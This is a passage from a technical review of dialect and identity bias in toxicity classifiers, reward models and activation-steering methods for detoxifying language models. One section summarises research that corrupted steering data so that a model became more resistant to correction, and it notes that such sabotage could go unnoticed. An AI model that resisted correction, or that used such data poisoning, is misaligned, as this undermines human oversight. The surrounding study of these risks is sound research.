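To test whether raters were misreading the dialect, Sap and colleagues had new raters judge 1,351 tweets. Some saw only the tweet, others were also told its likely dialect, and a third group were asked to consider the author's likely race. Without a hint, raters said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone, compared with 33.1% with the dialect hint and 30.1% with the race hint. On a scale where "no" counts as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1, both hints lowered the average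 from 0.55 to 0.44. When raters said whether a tweet offended *them*, only the race hint made a significant difference, lowering the average from 0.33 to 0.25.

The tweets were identical in all three conditions, so the drop must come from how people judged them. This is the best evidence in the paper that the dialect problem is largely annotation bias. But three quarters of the raters were white, and some may have given milder answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The averages also combine harmless and abusive AAE tweets, so we can't tell from them whether the hints corrected misreadings or made raters more lenient about real abuse.

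Sampling probably matters for AAE too. The smaller collection came from a Twitter search for terms in a hate speech database, and raters called 77% of the results offensive. Such a search finds tweets with reclaimed slurs and misses most everyday AAE. Adding everyday AAE tweets would help only if they were labeled correctly, and the experiment suggests that uninformed raters would mislabel many of them. Datasets therefore need better-informed raters or another source of labels for AAE, whereas for "gay" they mainly need more harmless examples.

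To avoid needing new raters or new text, Xia and colleagues trained a classifier to detect toxicity while penalizing it for relying on features that reveal AAE. This substantially reduced false alarms on AAE and had little effect on overall accuracy.

### Whether a higher flag rate proves bias

Later audits found the same pattern elsewhere. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections of tweets, and all five classifiers flagged AAE tweets as abusive more often. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, the classifier Makarov used as the main grader of steered models. Toxic-bert gave AAE tweets toxicity scores that were on average 1.8 times as high as those for tweets in standard American English, and "identity hate" scores that were 8.8 times as high.

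These audits compare different tweets by different people, so if the AAE tweets in a sample contain more real insults, even an unbiased classifier will flag more of them. Sap and colleagues concede in a footnote that they assume the average tweet is equally toxic in either dialect, and that checking this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms. Estimating dialect from words adds to the problem, because the tweets that a word-based model rates as most likely to be AAE may also be the most informal or profane. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, calls recognizing dialect from writing "tricky and contended".

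An audit can separate the effect of dialect from that of content by giving a classifier the same content in different dialects. For *Not Safe for All* (2026), Kim, Choi and Kim had a language model rewrite 4,616 image descriptions, about half of them harmful, in five dialects of English. They gave the originals and the rewrites to safety filters for image generators. One open filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless descriptions in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. Indian English made no difference, and Jamaican English lowered the rate.

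To test whether the filter reacts to any unusual spelling or grammar, the researchers added random typos to the standard descriptions until they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, by a numerical measure of similarity. The typos hardly changed the rate of false alarms. In one example, a description of a boy on a skateboard scored 0.05 in standard English, 0.92 in AAE and 0.04 with typos.

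Depending on the tool, a dialect can lead to more false alarms or to more missed harmful text. OpenAI's moderation service almost never flagged the harmless descriptions in any dialect, but it flagged slightly fewer of the harmful ones in AAE (26.9%, down from 30.0%).

Comparisons of matched texts depend on the quality of the translation. No native speaker checked these translations, and the AAE version of the skateboard description changed a "dynamic" jump to a "sick" one and added "and stuff". A filter could be reacting to slang that the translating model associates with Black speakers.

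*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) distinguishes resources that derive AAE from standard English, as this one does, from those that start with AAE written by its speakers. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) found problems with the second kind too, in a widely used set of AAE tweets that crowdworkers had translated into standard English. The workers were told to use proper punctuation and no emoticons, which made the translations more formal. They also removed swearwords they had been told to keep. In more than 10% of pairs, the AAE original had more swearwords than the translation, so an audit using these pairs partly measures a reaction to swearing.

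The equivalent test for identity terms changes the group name in a template sentence, as Dixon and colleagues did. In *When to Invoke*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied this test to two general-purpose language models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-3.1-8B. In one example, the estimated probability that a sentence was hateful was 0.88 for Black people, 0.69 for white people and 0.82 for immigrants. Equal scores are not always right, though, because the demand that a group "should not be allowed to live here" is probably more threatening to people whom others have tried to drive out.

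The researchers' remedy was to instruct the model to give all versions of a sentence nearly the same score. On one dataset, this cut the variance between groups from about 0.11 to about 0.00007. The drop is weak evidence of fairness, because the instruction also tells the model to add offsets of −0.01, 0 and +0.01 to the scores in turn, and those three offsets alone have a variance of 0.000067. The low variance therefore mostly reflects the model following the instruction, and the researchers did not measure whether the equalized scores were accurate.

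Another design keeps the suspicious word but changes how the sentence uses it. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes pairs from an existing test suite, HateCheck, such as "We fought hard for queer rights" and "That's only natural for a queer like you." Four classifiers tested with the suite in 2021 correctly classified only 18% to 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, but handled harmless profanity almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues think this is because training data contains many friendly uses of profanity but few reclaimed uses of slurs, which would again be a sampling problem.

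They also tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 system-language combinations, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling harmful uses from harmless ones. They warn against auditing only for false alarms, because a system that handles a language poorly may flag almost nothing in it and so appear fair to its speakers.

All of these designs control the content, but someone still has to decide whether it is toxic. Relabelling by in-group raters, as in ModelCitizens, addresses that part of the objection. If people who speak the dialect or belong to the group judge a text harmless, a flag on it is hard to defend as a response to real hostility. This method works on natural text without translation, provided enough in-group raters judge each text.

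Together, the matched tests suggest that hostility alone does not explain the higher flag rates. The size and even the direction of the effect vary with the dialect, the translation and the tool, so the tests do not support a single figure such as "twice as toxic".

### Reward models

Developers who fine-tune a language model on people's preferences often first train a reward model, which scores answers to predict how much people would like them. The language model then learns to produce high-scoring answers. DPO skips the separate reward model, but the log-ratio it computes for each answer can serve as such a score. If these scores are biased against AAE, that bias could reach a language model even if its developers never used a toxicity classifier.

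*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) audited 17 reward models, including some trained with DPO. The researchers took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. A dialect detector classed the texts as mostly WAE. The researchers converted them to AAE with ten grammar rules and ten spelling rules, so "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" AAE speakers had checked the rules in earlier work, rating the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

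The reward models ranked the better answer first 4 percentage points less often on average in AAE than in WAE. All 17 did worse, by 1 to 7 points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In WAE, one model scored a refusal of the PIN question above an answer that gave out a PIN, but in AAE it scored the refusal lower. RewardBench covers helpfulness as well as safety, so the 4-point drop does not specifically measure bias about toxicity.

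The researchers also compared each model's scores for the same answer in both dialects. Every model scored the WAE versions higher, by a large margin of between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. This pattern did not hold for 2,365 AAE texts that people had written or spoken and that people had translated into WAE. On those, six models scored the WAE higher, nine scored the AAE higher and two showed no clear difference.

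Mire and colleagues attribute the discrepancy partly to the type of text, since the human-written examples were mostly social media posts with no prompt. Another possible reason is that the models favour originals over translations. The first test used rules to translate original WAE into AAE, while the second paired original AAE with WAE translations, some of them stilted. Most of the human-written pairs come from the tweet collection that Harvey and colleagues criticized, where one translation ends "I would request you that you stop". If the models do favour originals, the first test overstates the penalty for AAE and the second understates it.

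This explanation applies less to the drop in accuracy, because both answers to a prompt were translated using the same rules. The drop could still reflect clumsy translation that obscures which answer is better, rather than bias against AAE. The best-supported conclusion is that these reward models are less reliable on AAE-like text. It is uncertain how much they would penalize the AAE that people actually write.

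When the prompt was in AAE, all 17 models scored a WAE answer higher than an AAE one. Training a language model on these scores would teach it to answer AAE speakers in WAE. Whether that is bad depends on what those speakers want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers found a chatbot less trustworthy when it used AAE than when it used standard English.

### What happens when developers repair a classifier

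If a classifier sees too few harmless examples of some kind of text, developers can add more or give the existing ones more weight. Kim and colleagues tried this for dialect. They trained a small classifier on standard American English alone, and its false alarm rates for dialects and standard English differed by an average of 11.5 percentage points. Training on equal amounts of all six varieties removed the gap, and so did a mix with only 1% dialect text.

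This result shows what extra AAE text can do when the labels are right. Each dialect description kept the label of its standard English original, so no rater had a chance to misread it. The result therefore only seems to contradict the idea that more AAE text cannot fix the problem. It probably also overstates how well the method works, because the same model translated both the training and test descriptions.

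The results are less clear-cut with real comments. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained classifiers on 160,000 news comments from a Jigsaw dataset and looked at harmless and toxic comments that mention any of eight identities. Surana trained one classifier on the comments as they were and another with up to 50 times the normal weight on comments from rare combinations of identity and label.

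BPSN AUC measures how often a classifier gives a random toxic comment that mentions no identity a higher score than a random harmless comment that mentions a particular identity, such as Muslims. A perfect classifier gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) introduced it as part of a set of measures for detecting bias without choosing a cut-off score.

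The second is calibration. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 comments it scores at 0.8 are toxic. Calibration error is the average distance between the scores and the true shares of toxic comments. The calibration gap in the table is the error on comments that mention an identity minus the error on comments that mention none, so zero would mean equal treatment.

| Identity mentioned | Ranking, normal training | Ranking, reweighted | Calibration gap, normal training | Calibration gap, reweighted |
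|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.077 | 0.232 |
| Black | 0.764 | 0.822 | 0.085 | 0.230 |
| Gay or lesbian | 0.801 | 0.917 | 0.087 | 0.153 |
| Muslim | 0.823 | 0.910 | 0.061 | 0.092 |
| Jewish | 0.850 | 0.928 | 0.134 | 0.160 |
| Male | 0.865 | 0.925 | 0.033 | 0.085 |
| Female | 0.880 | 0.940 | 0.029 | 0.069 |
| Christian | 0.912 | 0.972 | 0.032 | 0.049 |

Reweighting improved the ranking for all eight identities but widened every calibration gap, roughly tripling it for comments that mention white or Black people. The two results are compatible because ranking depends only on the order of the scores. The average score of harmless comments about white people fell from 0.21 to 0.13, which helps the ranking, but the share scoring above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%. A likely reason is that a few heavily weighted examples trained the classifier to give extreme scores to similar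 text.

A website that removes everything above 0.9 would therefore delete more harmless comments about white people after this fairness measure than before it. Sending uncertain cases to a human moderator would not help much, because the classifier gives these harmless comments high toxicity scores. After reweighting, the classifier also more often ranked toxic comments about white people below harmless comments without identity terms. It ranked the toxic comments higher 83% of the time, down from 95%.

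Surana also tried Group DRO, which keeps shifting weight to whichever group the classifier handles worst. This left no significant calibration gaps, but only because the scores became unreliable for everyone. The error on comments without identity terms rose from 0.010 to 0.118.

Some of the groups are small, with 146 test comments for "Black" and 83 for "Jewish". Small samples tend to inflate calibration error, so part of the gap under normal training may be an artefact, but sample size is unlikely to explain why the gap tripled on the same comments. A more basic limitation is that both measures treat the raters' labels as correct. If raters systematically misjudged comments about some group, a classifier that copied them perfectly would have excellent ranking and no calibration gap.

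### One tool as labeller, filter and grader

The same blind spot affects research that relied on Perspective API, because of the circularity Hartmann and colleagues describe. Researchers trained detoxification methods on text the API had labelled, developers used it to filter their language models' training data, and researchers then evaluated the finished models with it or with benchmarks based on its scores.

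If a biased classifier grades a language model's toxicity, losing the ability to write African American English (AAE) could look like an improvement. Suppose a model writes only harmless text, a tenth of it in AAE and the rest in White-aligned English (WAE), and the grader has the false-alarm rates of the first classifier that Sap and colleagues trained, 46.3% for AAE and 9.0% for WAE. The grader will flag 0.1 × 46.3% + 0.9 × 9.0%, or 12.7%, of the model's output. If filtering has removed AAE from the training data and the model no longer writes it, the figure drops to 9.0%. Measured toxicity has fallen by 29% although none of the text was toxic, and a competing model that can still write AAE looks worse.

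Hartmann and colleagues base this argument on how the papers used the tool, but they have not measured how much the cycle amplified any error. Experiments on the models would be needed to show whether detoxification makes them worse at processing AAE.

Once Perspective closes, researchers will not be able to use it to score a new model's output, so they cannot compare the model's toxicity directly with figures in older papers. Such comparisons were already shaky, because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without letting researchers specify a version. The rescoring that roughly halved the number of toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark. After the closure, researchers who suspect that an old result depended on the classifier's version will not be able to rerun the test.

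Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to compare a replacement with Perspective on the same texts and to continue studying Perspective's biases. The archive does not cover text that future models write. Matching the archived scores would also be a poor goal for a replacement, because a classifier that reproduced them exactly would over-flag the same dialects and identity terms as Perspective.

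## How biased labels tilt a steering direction

If raters flag harmless text in a dialect more often than other harmless text, comments labelled toxic will, on average, contain more of that dialect than comments labelled non-toxic. A difference-in-means steering direction then points partly towards the dialect.

### A simplified model

Suppose that a comment's activation at some layer is a sum of three parts:

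h = b + tτ + dδ.

Here t is 1 if the comment is actually toxic, d is 1 if it is in the dialect, and each is otherwise 0. The vectors τ and δ are the changes that toxicity and the dialect make to the activation, and b is everything else, such as the topic. This model simplifies real activations by assuming that toxicity changes every comment's activation in the same way, and that b has the same average among comments raters flagged as toxic and those they did not.

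The average activation of the flagged comments then contains τ in proportion to the share of them that are really toxic, and δ in proportion to the share that are in dialect. Subtracting the average of the unflagged comments cancels b and leaves

v = [P(toxic | flagged) − P(toxic | unflagged)] τ + [P(dialect | flagged) − P(dialect | unflagged)] δ.

With perfect labels, the coefficient of τ is 1. The coefficient of δ is 0 only if dialect is equally common among flagged and unflagged comments. Either annotation bias or sampling bias can make it positive, and it is impossible to tell from v which one did. Collecting equal numbers of flagged and unflagged comments, as Makarov did, does not help, because the formula depends only on the shares within each set.

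Take 1,000 comments, 200 of them in dialect. In both groups 20% are truly toxic, which makes 40 dialect comments and 160 others, and raters flag all of these. They also wrongly flag 25% of the harmless dialect comments (40 of 160) and 5% of the other harmless comments (32 of 640). Of the 272 flagged comments, 200 are toxic and 80 are in dialect. Of the 728 unflagged comments, none is toxic and 120 are in dialect. So

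v = (200/272 − 0) τ + (80/272 − 120/728) δ = 0.735τ + 0.129δ.

If τ and δ are equally long and at right angles, v is about 10 degrees off τ.

If the raters in this example had made the same number of mistakes, 72, but wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless comments in each group, dialect would make up 20% of both the flagged and the unflagged comments, and δ would drop out. The vector would be 0.735τ, which is shorter than τ but points in the same direction. A developer can compensate for a short vector by raising the strength α, but changing α can't correct a vector that points in the wrong direction. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) gives a general form of this result, in which flipping each label with probability σ, for σ below one half, multiplies the mean-difference vector by 1 − 2σ. Flipping 20% of labels at random therefore shortens the vector to 60% of its original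 length without changing its direction.

Changing the example shows what makes the tilt larger.

| Change to the example | Toxicity part | Dialect part | Angle from τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.735 | 0.129 | 10° |
| Same number of mistakes, spread evenly | 0.735 | 0 | 0° |
| Half of the comments in dialect instead of a fifth | 0.625 | 0.184 | 16° |
| False flags on 46.3% of harmless dialect comments and 9.0% of the rest | 0.603 | 0.215 | 20° |

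Adding more dialect text makes the tilt worse if the same raters label it. The last row uses the false-alarm rates of a classifier that Sap and colleagues trained, so a developer who replaces raters with a similar classifier could double the tilt.

Rare words tilt the steering direction much less. In the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues studied, "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments and, by the same arithmetic as before, in about 0.2% of the harmless ones. With perfect labels, the direction would be τ + 0.028δ, where δ now stands for the word, and the tilt would be under 2 degrees. The word misled Jigsaw's early classifiers, but it barely changes the average because few comments contain it. A broader feature, such as any mention of a minority, would be more common and could tilt the direction more.

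The angles assume that τ and δ are equally long. If δ is half as long as τ, the 10 degrees become 5, and if it is twice as long, they become 19. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* provides good evidence that a dialect direction exists. It computed one in each of six models, as the average difference between the model's activations on 7,000 AAE tweets and on their translations into standard English. Adding this direction at four layers made the models choose an AAE continuation of AAE text 18 to 24 percentage points more often. But the researchers scaled the direction to a standard length, so their results don't show how its original length compares with that of a toxicity direction.

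*The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that matched texts in standard English and AAE have very similar hidden states, which suggests that δ is short. Even a short δ may matter a good deal. Among the rewordings that preserved meaning, the AAE versions had the hidden states closest to the originals, but the models answered questions least accurately when given those versions.

### What the tilted direction does to text

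Additive steering subtracts αv from the state of every token. In the worked example, it subtracts 0.735ατ and 0.129αδ. At α = 3, the strength Makarov used, these are 2.2τ and 0.39δ. A harmless comment in dialect loses 39% of the component that marks it as dialect. A comment in standard English moves just as far in the same direction, although it had no dialect component to lose. A developer who raises α to get lower toxicity scores also increases the push away from dialect in proportion.

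This in effect subtracts a small amount of the AAE direction, which *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* warns could amplify bias. Before any steering, all six models already predicted standard English continuations better than AAE ones, even after AAE text.

Projection works differently. With v̂ as the steering direction scaled to length 1, it replaces h with

h' = h − (h · v̂) v̂,

which removes whatever part of the state lies along v̂ and leaves the rest. In the example v̂ = 0.985τ + 0.173δ, if τ and δ have length 1. A state that consists only of δ loses 0.173² of it, or about 3%. It also picks up −0.17τ, as if the comment were less toxic than an ordinary harmless one. A state that consists only of τ loses 97% of its toxicity but also moves 0.17 away from the dialect. So in this model, projection leaves the dialect component of harmless text nearly intact and does most of its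 pushing against dialect in text that really is toxic.

That comparison favours projection partly because it ignores b. In real models b usually has some component along v̂, and projection removes that too, whatever its function. In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) saw this in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, when they skipped a step that protects the average activation of ordinary text. Toxicity fell further, from 26.8% to 9.9%, but the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text roughly tripled and it wrote nonsense.

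A steering vector tilted by 10 degrees still works almost as well against toxicity, because the cosine of 10 degrees is 0.985, so toxicity scores would hardly reveal the tilt. A better test is to apply the vector to text that needs no correction. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) reports such a test for a logical error. A small Llama model judged whether one sentence follows from another and always answered that it did, even when asked whether "Alice is married to Bob" implies that Alice is married to Alice. The researchers computed a steering vector from successful minus failed answers. Applying it only to the kinds of question the model got wrong raised accuracy on those questions to 100%.

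Then they applied the vector to questions the model already answered correctly 99.6% of the time, and accuracy fell to 40.4%. The successes and failures in their data differed in the answer given as well as in the quality of the reasoning, and the vector had mostly captured the answer. The two differences overlapped almost completely, a far stronger confound than the one in the worked example. But a developer who tests a detoxified model only on toxic prompts would miss the same kind of damage to its performance on harmless AAE.

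### Deliberately corrupted data

Researchers cannot observe the true τ and δ in a trained model, but they can corrupt a dataset in known ways and check whether the direction changes as the simplified model predicts. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, did this for six traits, including power-seeking and the wish to survive, in three small open models. For each trait, they used 800 training pairs, with one answer that showed the trait and one that did not. They then measured how strongly the steered model preferred the answer that showed the trait on 200 further questions.

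The results of two experiments with corrupted data fit the model. Replacing up to 40% of the data with random strings of characters shortened the vector but hardly turned it, and in most cases steering worked about as well as before. Swapping the labels within pairs shortened the vector much more, again with little turning. Steering became clearly weaker once more than about 20% of the pairs were swapped, though according to the paper, a developer could avoid nearly all of this loss by adjusting the strength.

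Replacing part of the data with pairs for another trait had a different result. The vector turned towards that trait, and steering the Llama model with it then induced the trait. For instance, mixing data about resisting correction into data about cooperating with other AIs made the model less cooperative and more resistant to correction. In the other two models, the intended trait weakened in much the same way, but the injected trait did not always appear.

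Biased dialect labels are closer to this last kind of corruption, because the mistakes have something in common. But Anderson and colleagues replaced whole pairs, while a wrongly flagged comment spoils only the toxic side. In the worked example, 40 of the 272 flagged comments, or 15%, are harmless dialect. In Anderson and colleagues' experiments, the intended trait still responded to steering with 10% to 20% corruption. This robustness could hide the dialect bias, because the toxicity score would fall as expected and a developer would have no reason to suspect the data. They make the same point about sabotage, where an injected trait could go unnoticed because the main one still responds.

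They also tried to repair the vector by replacing the ordinary average with a robust mean, an average designed to resist bad data. Lee and Valiant's version worked best. It uses the ordinary mean to find the central part of the data and gives points outside it less weight the farther away they are. It restored most of the performance lost to gibberish and swapped labels, and usually reduced the influence of an injected trait. It was less reliable when the two traits were similar. When the wealth-seeking data contained power-seeking examples, it sometimes treated the good examples as outliers and turned the vector further towards power-seeking. Three other robust estimators did little better than the ordinary mean, and using ten times as much data did not solve the problem.

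A robust mean might not help with dialect at all. Wrongly flagged dialect comments lie far from the centre of the flagged set, so they would rightly lose weight. But correctly labelled dialect comments are a minority far from the centre of the unflagged set, so they would lose weight too, which removes some of the evidence that dialect can be harmless. If the estimator halves the weight of both groups, the direction in the worked example becomes 0.794τ + 0.148δ, which is 10.6 degrees off τ instead of 10.

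### A direction that is mostly topic

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately created sampling bias. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the instructions in its data into five groups by topic. Then they built two correctly labeled datasets of the same size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and in the other about 90% of the examples came from a single topic.

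Each direction was the concept's average activation minus the mean of all the concepts' averages, a close relative of difference in means. In the skewed data, the concept's direction had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic's own direction, so the two were only 32 degrees apart. The steering score, which combines expression of the concept, fluency, and relevance to the instruction, fell from 0.565 to 0.306.

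The simplified model cannot produce a cosine this high if the topic and concept vectors are equally long and at right angles. With a 90% skew, the topic's share of each of the two sets can differ by at most 0.9, which limits the cosine to 0.67. Either the topic vector is at least 1.8 times as long as the concept vectors, or the concepts already overlap with the topic. The assumption of equal lengths can therefore be badly wrong, and the figure of 10 degrees is unreliable for a dialect without measurement.

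When the researchers knew the topic direction, they subtracted the part of the steering vector along it, which raised the score to 0.583. Their method needs no topic labels. It finds directions along which the target concept's examples vary more than those of the other concepts, and keeps only the part of the steering vector in those directions. This cut the vector's cosine with the topic direction to 0.071 and gave a score of 0.543.

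Dialect bias would be a harder case for this method, which discards features that vary at least as much in the comparison data as in the target data. In the worked example, 29% of flagged comments and 16% of unflagged ones are in dialect, so dialect varies more among the flagged comments, and the method might well keep it as part of toxicity. Subtracting a known dialect direction is more dependable if someone has measured that direction on good AAE text. But if the model represents dialect and toxicity in overlapping ways, the subtraction also removes some of the toxicity signal.

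### Paired rewrites

Developers can avoid sampling bias by collecting their data in pairs, with each toxic text next to a harmless version of the same text. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) has an example in which "You made a mistake" follows the same sentence with an insult at the end. The topic, the tone and the dialect are the same in both, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels them:

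(b + τ + dδ) − (b + dδ) = τ.

This holds for every pair, so the number of toxic texts in dialect does not matter. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) likewise uses the difference between class averages when its data is unpaired, but when matched alternatives exist, it contrasts them within each input to reduce confounding by content.

The cancellation works only if the rewriter changes nothing but the toxicity. Suppose someone rewrites the 272 flagged comments of the worked example and puts every clean version into standard English. A toxic dialect comment now differs from its rewrite by τ + δ. A harmless dialect comment that raters flagged by mistake differs from its rewrite by δ alone, since dialect is all there was to remove. The average difference is

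v = (200/272) τ + (80/272) δ = 0.735τ + 0.294δ,

almost 22 degrees off τ, or more than twice the tilt of the unpaired data. Unpaired data at least includes some dialect among the non-toxic comments, and these rewrites include none. If the rewriter keeps the dialect and returns the wrongly flagged comments unchanged, v is 0.735τ and the tilt disappears. So whoever writes the clean versions can reintroduce the raters' bias or undo it.

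In *AraDetox*, El-Haj (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite 10,500 harmful Arabic posts in Modern Standard Arabic and three regional varieties, giving 84,000 rewrites. In the regional versions, the models had to remove the abuse and adapt the dialect at the same time, so El-Haj warns that differences from the original post cannot be attributed to detoxification alone. Even a good rewrite can change the register. One post calls someone a dog and a pig, and its clean version says that the person is "behaving in an unacceptable manner". A steering vector computed from many such pairs would probably make a model more formal as well as more polite.

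The same dataset could also be used to correct the toxicity direction. It has a clean version of each post in all four varieties, so a researcher could estimate the dialect directions by comparing these versions, then remove those directions from the toxicity direction. The estimates would only be as good as the dialect the models wrote, which El-Haj checked by comparing it statistically with other texts, not by asking native speakers whether it sounded authentic.

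Uppaal and colleagues used English pairs with a similar weakness. The clean half came from Wikipedia, and the toxic half was generated with PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to shift a model's hidden states. They subtracted the activations within each pair, used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which the differences were largest, and projected those directions out of the model's weights. For GPT-2 they removed two directions. The words closest to one of them included several swearwords, but also "really" and "kinda", which are casual rather than toxic and are rare in an encyclopedia.

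The method does tolerate swapped labels. When Uppaal and colleagues swapped the toxic and non-toxic labels in up to half of the pairs, the edit worked as well as before, while DPO got worse. Swapping a pair only reverses the sign of its difference, and if the differences are the rows of a matrix T, the directions depend on TᵀT, which stays the same when a row changes sign. But this protects only against swapped labels. If the clean texts are consistently more formal than the toxic ones, that difference is in every row, however the pair is labelled.

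Im and Li (2025) proved in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that, for paired data, the average difference is the best constant shift, by mean squared error, for turning examples without a trait into examples with it. The average difference also beat directions from a classifier and from principal component analysis in nearly all of their tests. Like the theorem of Singh and colleagues, the proof takes the data as given. If the pairs differ in dialect as well as toxicity, the best shift includes the dialect difference too.

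### When the model itself links dialect and toxicity

So far τ and δ have been at right angles. If the model already represents dialect and toxicity in similar directions, subtracting the toxicity direction also changes the dialect component, even when the labels are perfect. If both vectors have length 1 and the cosine between them is ρ, subtracting τ lowers the state's component along δ by ρ. With the biased labels of the worked example, subtracting v lowers it by 0.735ρ + 0.129. At ρ = 0.3 that is 0.35, and almost two thirds of it comes from the overlap in the model's representations rather than from the raters.

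*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of overlap entanglement. It defines a feature's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other feature's. Some entanglement is unavoidable, because a language model has to represent more features than it has dimensions. In a toy model with 12 features and 4 dimensions, average entanglement could not fall below 0.43, and in practice it was around 0.8. Features with little training data in this model were more entangled than the rest, and the gap closed as the researchers added data.

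Developers usually filter toxic text out of a language model's initial training data. Li and colleagues suspected that this makes toxicity a rarer feature and therefore more entangled with other features inside the model. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on the same amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. Simple classifiers detected toxicity from the model's activations somewhat more accurately in the version trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained with none.

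The models trained on 4chan text wrote more toxic text at first but were easier to detoxify. Perspective API graded the output in the table from 0 to 100. The last column is the average prediction error on ordinary web text (lower is better).

| Training data and steering | Toxicity on ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No 4chan, unsteered | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
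| No 4chan, weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| No 4chan, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, unsteered | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

For the same small rise in error, weak steering removed far more toxicity from the model trained with 4chan data than from the one trained without it, which supports the idea that toxicity had become easier to separate. But strong steering damaged the model with 4chan data more, which one would not expect if entanglement were lower. Fine-tuning also worked better after training on some toxic data. After DPO, toxicity on the ToxiGen prompts was 27.5 for the model trained with 10% 4chan text, compared with 38.9 for the model trained without it.

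Li and colleagues directly measured entanglement only in the toy model and did not study dialect, so it is unknown whether 4chan text separates toxicity from AAE in particular. Their toy result does suggest that filtering could make dialect and toxicity more entangled before anyone computes a steering direction. A filter that over-flags AAE removes harmless AAE along with the abuse, so the dialect becomes scarce too, and scarce features may be the ones that become entangled.

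### Why the theory does not favour steering or fine-tuning

A fixed steering vector cannot take context into account. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expresses a layer's output as Wh + b, where the state h depends on the text and b is a constant. Steering changes only b. Fine-tuning can also change W, and its effect on the output, ΔWh + Δb, then depends on the text. A fine-tuned model can therefore in principle learn to avoid a word when it is an insult and keep it when it is friendly, while a fixed vector adds the same shift in both cases.

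A single steering vector works better when toxic texts are similar to one another. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found across 36 datasets that steering is more effective when examples with and without a trait form well-separated clusters along the difference between their means. Harmless comments mislabeled as toxic make these clusters overlap more, so biased labels may make steering less effective as well as less fair. A developer who compensates by increasing the steering strength also steers the model more strongly away from dialect.

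Some forms of steering depend on the text. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) trained small functions that compute a different shift for each state. On average, this method came within 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% as many parameters. They also showed mathematically that small changes to weights and to activations have closely related effects, though each can do things the other cannot. So a method's exposure to biased labels may depend less on whether it edits weights or activations than on whether its effect can vary with the text.

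That flexibility can also work against a dialect, because a method that can learn context can learn the raters' mistakes in more detail. Uppaal and colleagues derived the first step of DPO for a simplified model and found that it also relies on differences between the activations of toxic and non-toxic text, so at this stage DPO picks up much the same tilt as steering. After that the two diverge, because the DPO loss gives each pair an influence on training proportional to σ(−βz), where z is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. All pairs start with equal influence. Pairs lose influence as the model learns to rank them the way the raters did, while pairs it still ranks the other way gain influence, including those the raters got wrong.

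Difference in means never makes that adjustment. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) shows that, when the classes are equally large, this method gives the best linear classifier, up to scale, under the unhinged loss. This loss is a straight line, so every example counts equally however badly the classifier handles it. A few hundred mislabelled comments can still change the direction of the average, but their weight does not grow during training. Evenly spread mistakes therefore tend to harm DPO more than difference in means, as they did in the label-swapping experiment.

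Systematic labeling mistakes are easier for a model to learn than random ones because they form a pattern. In experiments for *BA-DPO* (2026), a model signed its answers with names from different groups equally often before preference training, so any later imbalance must have come from the raters' choices. With ordinary DPO, every model tested learned the raters' bias in every setting. Estimating how much a given attribute sways the raters and adjusting for it during training removed most of the bias.

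A model fine-tuned on labels from the raters in the worked example could learn to avoid harmless dialect five times as often as other harmless text, and otherwise leave the dialect alone. Steering with α = 3 would instead subtract 0.39δ from the model's activations on everything it reads and writes. Which harms speakers of the dialect more depends on the length of δ, the strength of the steering and how closely the fine-tuned model fits its labels, none of which the algebra determines.

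## Experiments of 2021 on fine-tuning, steering and filtering

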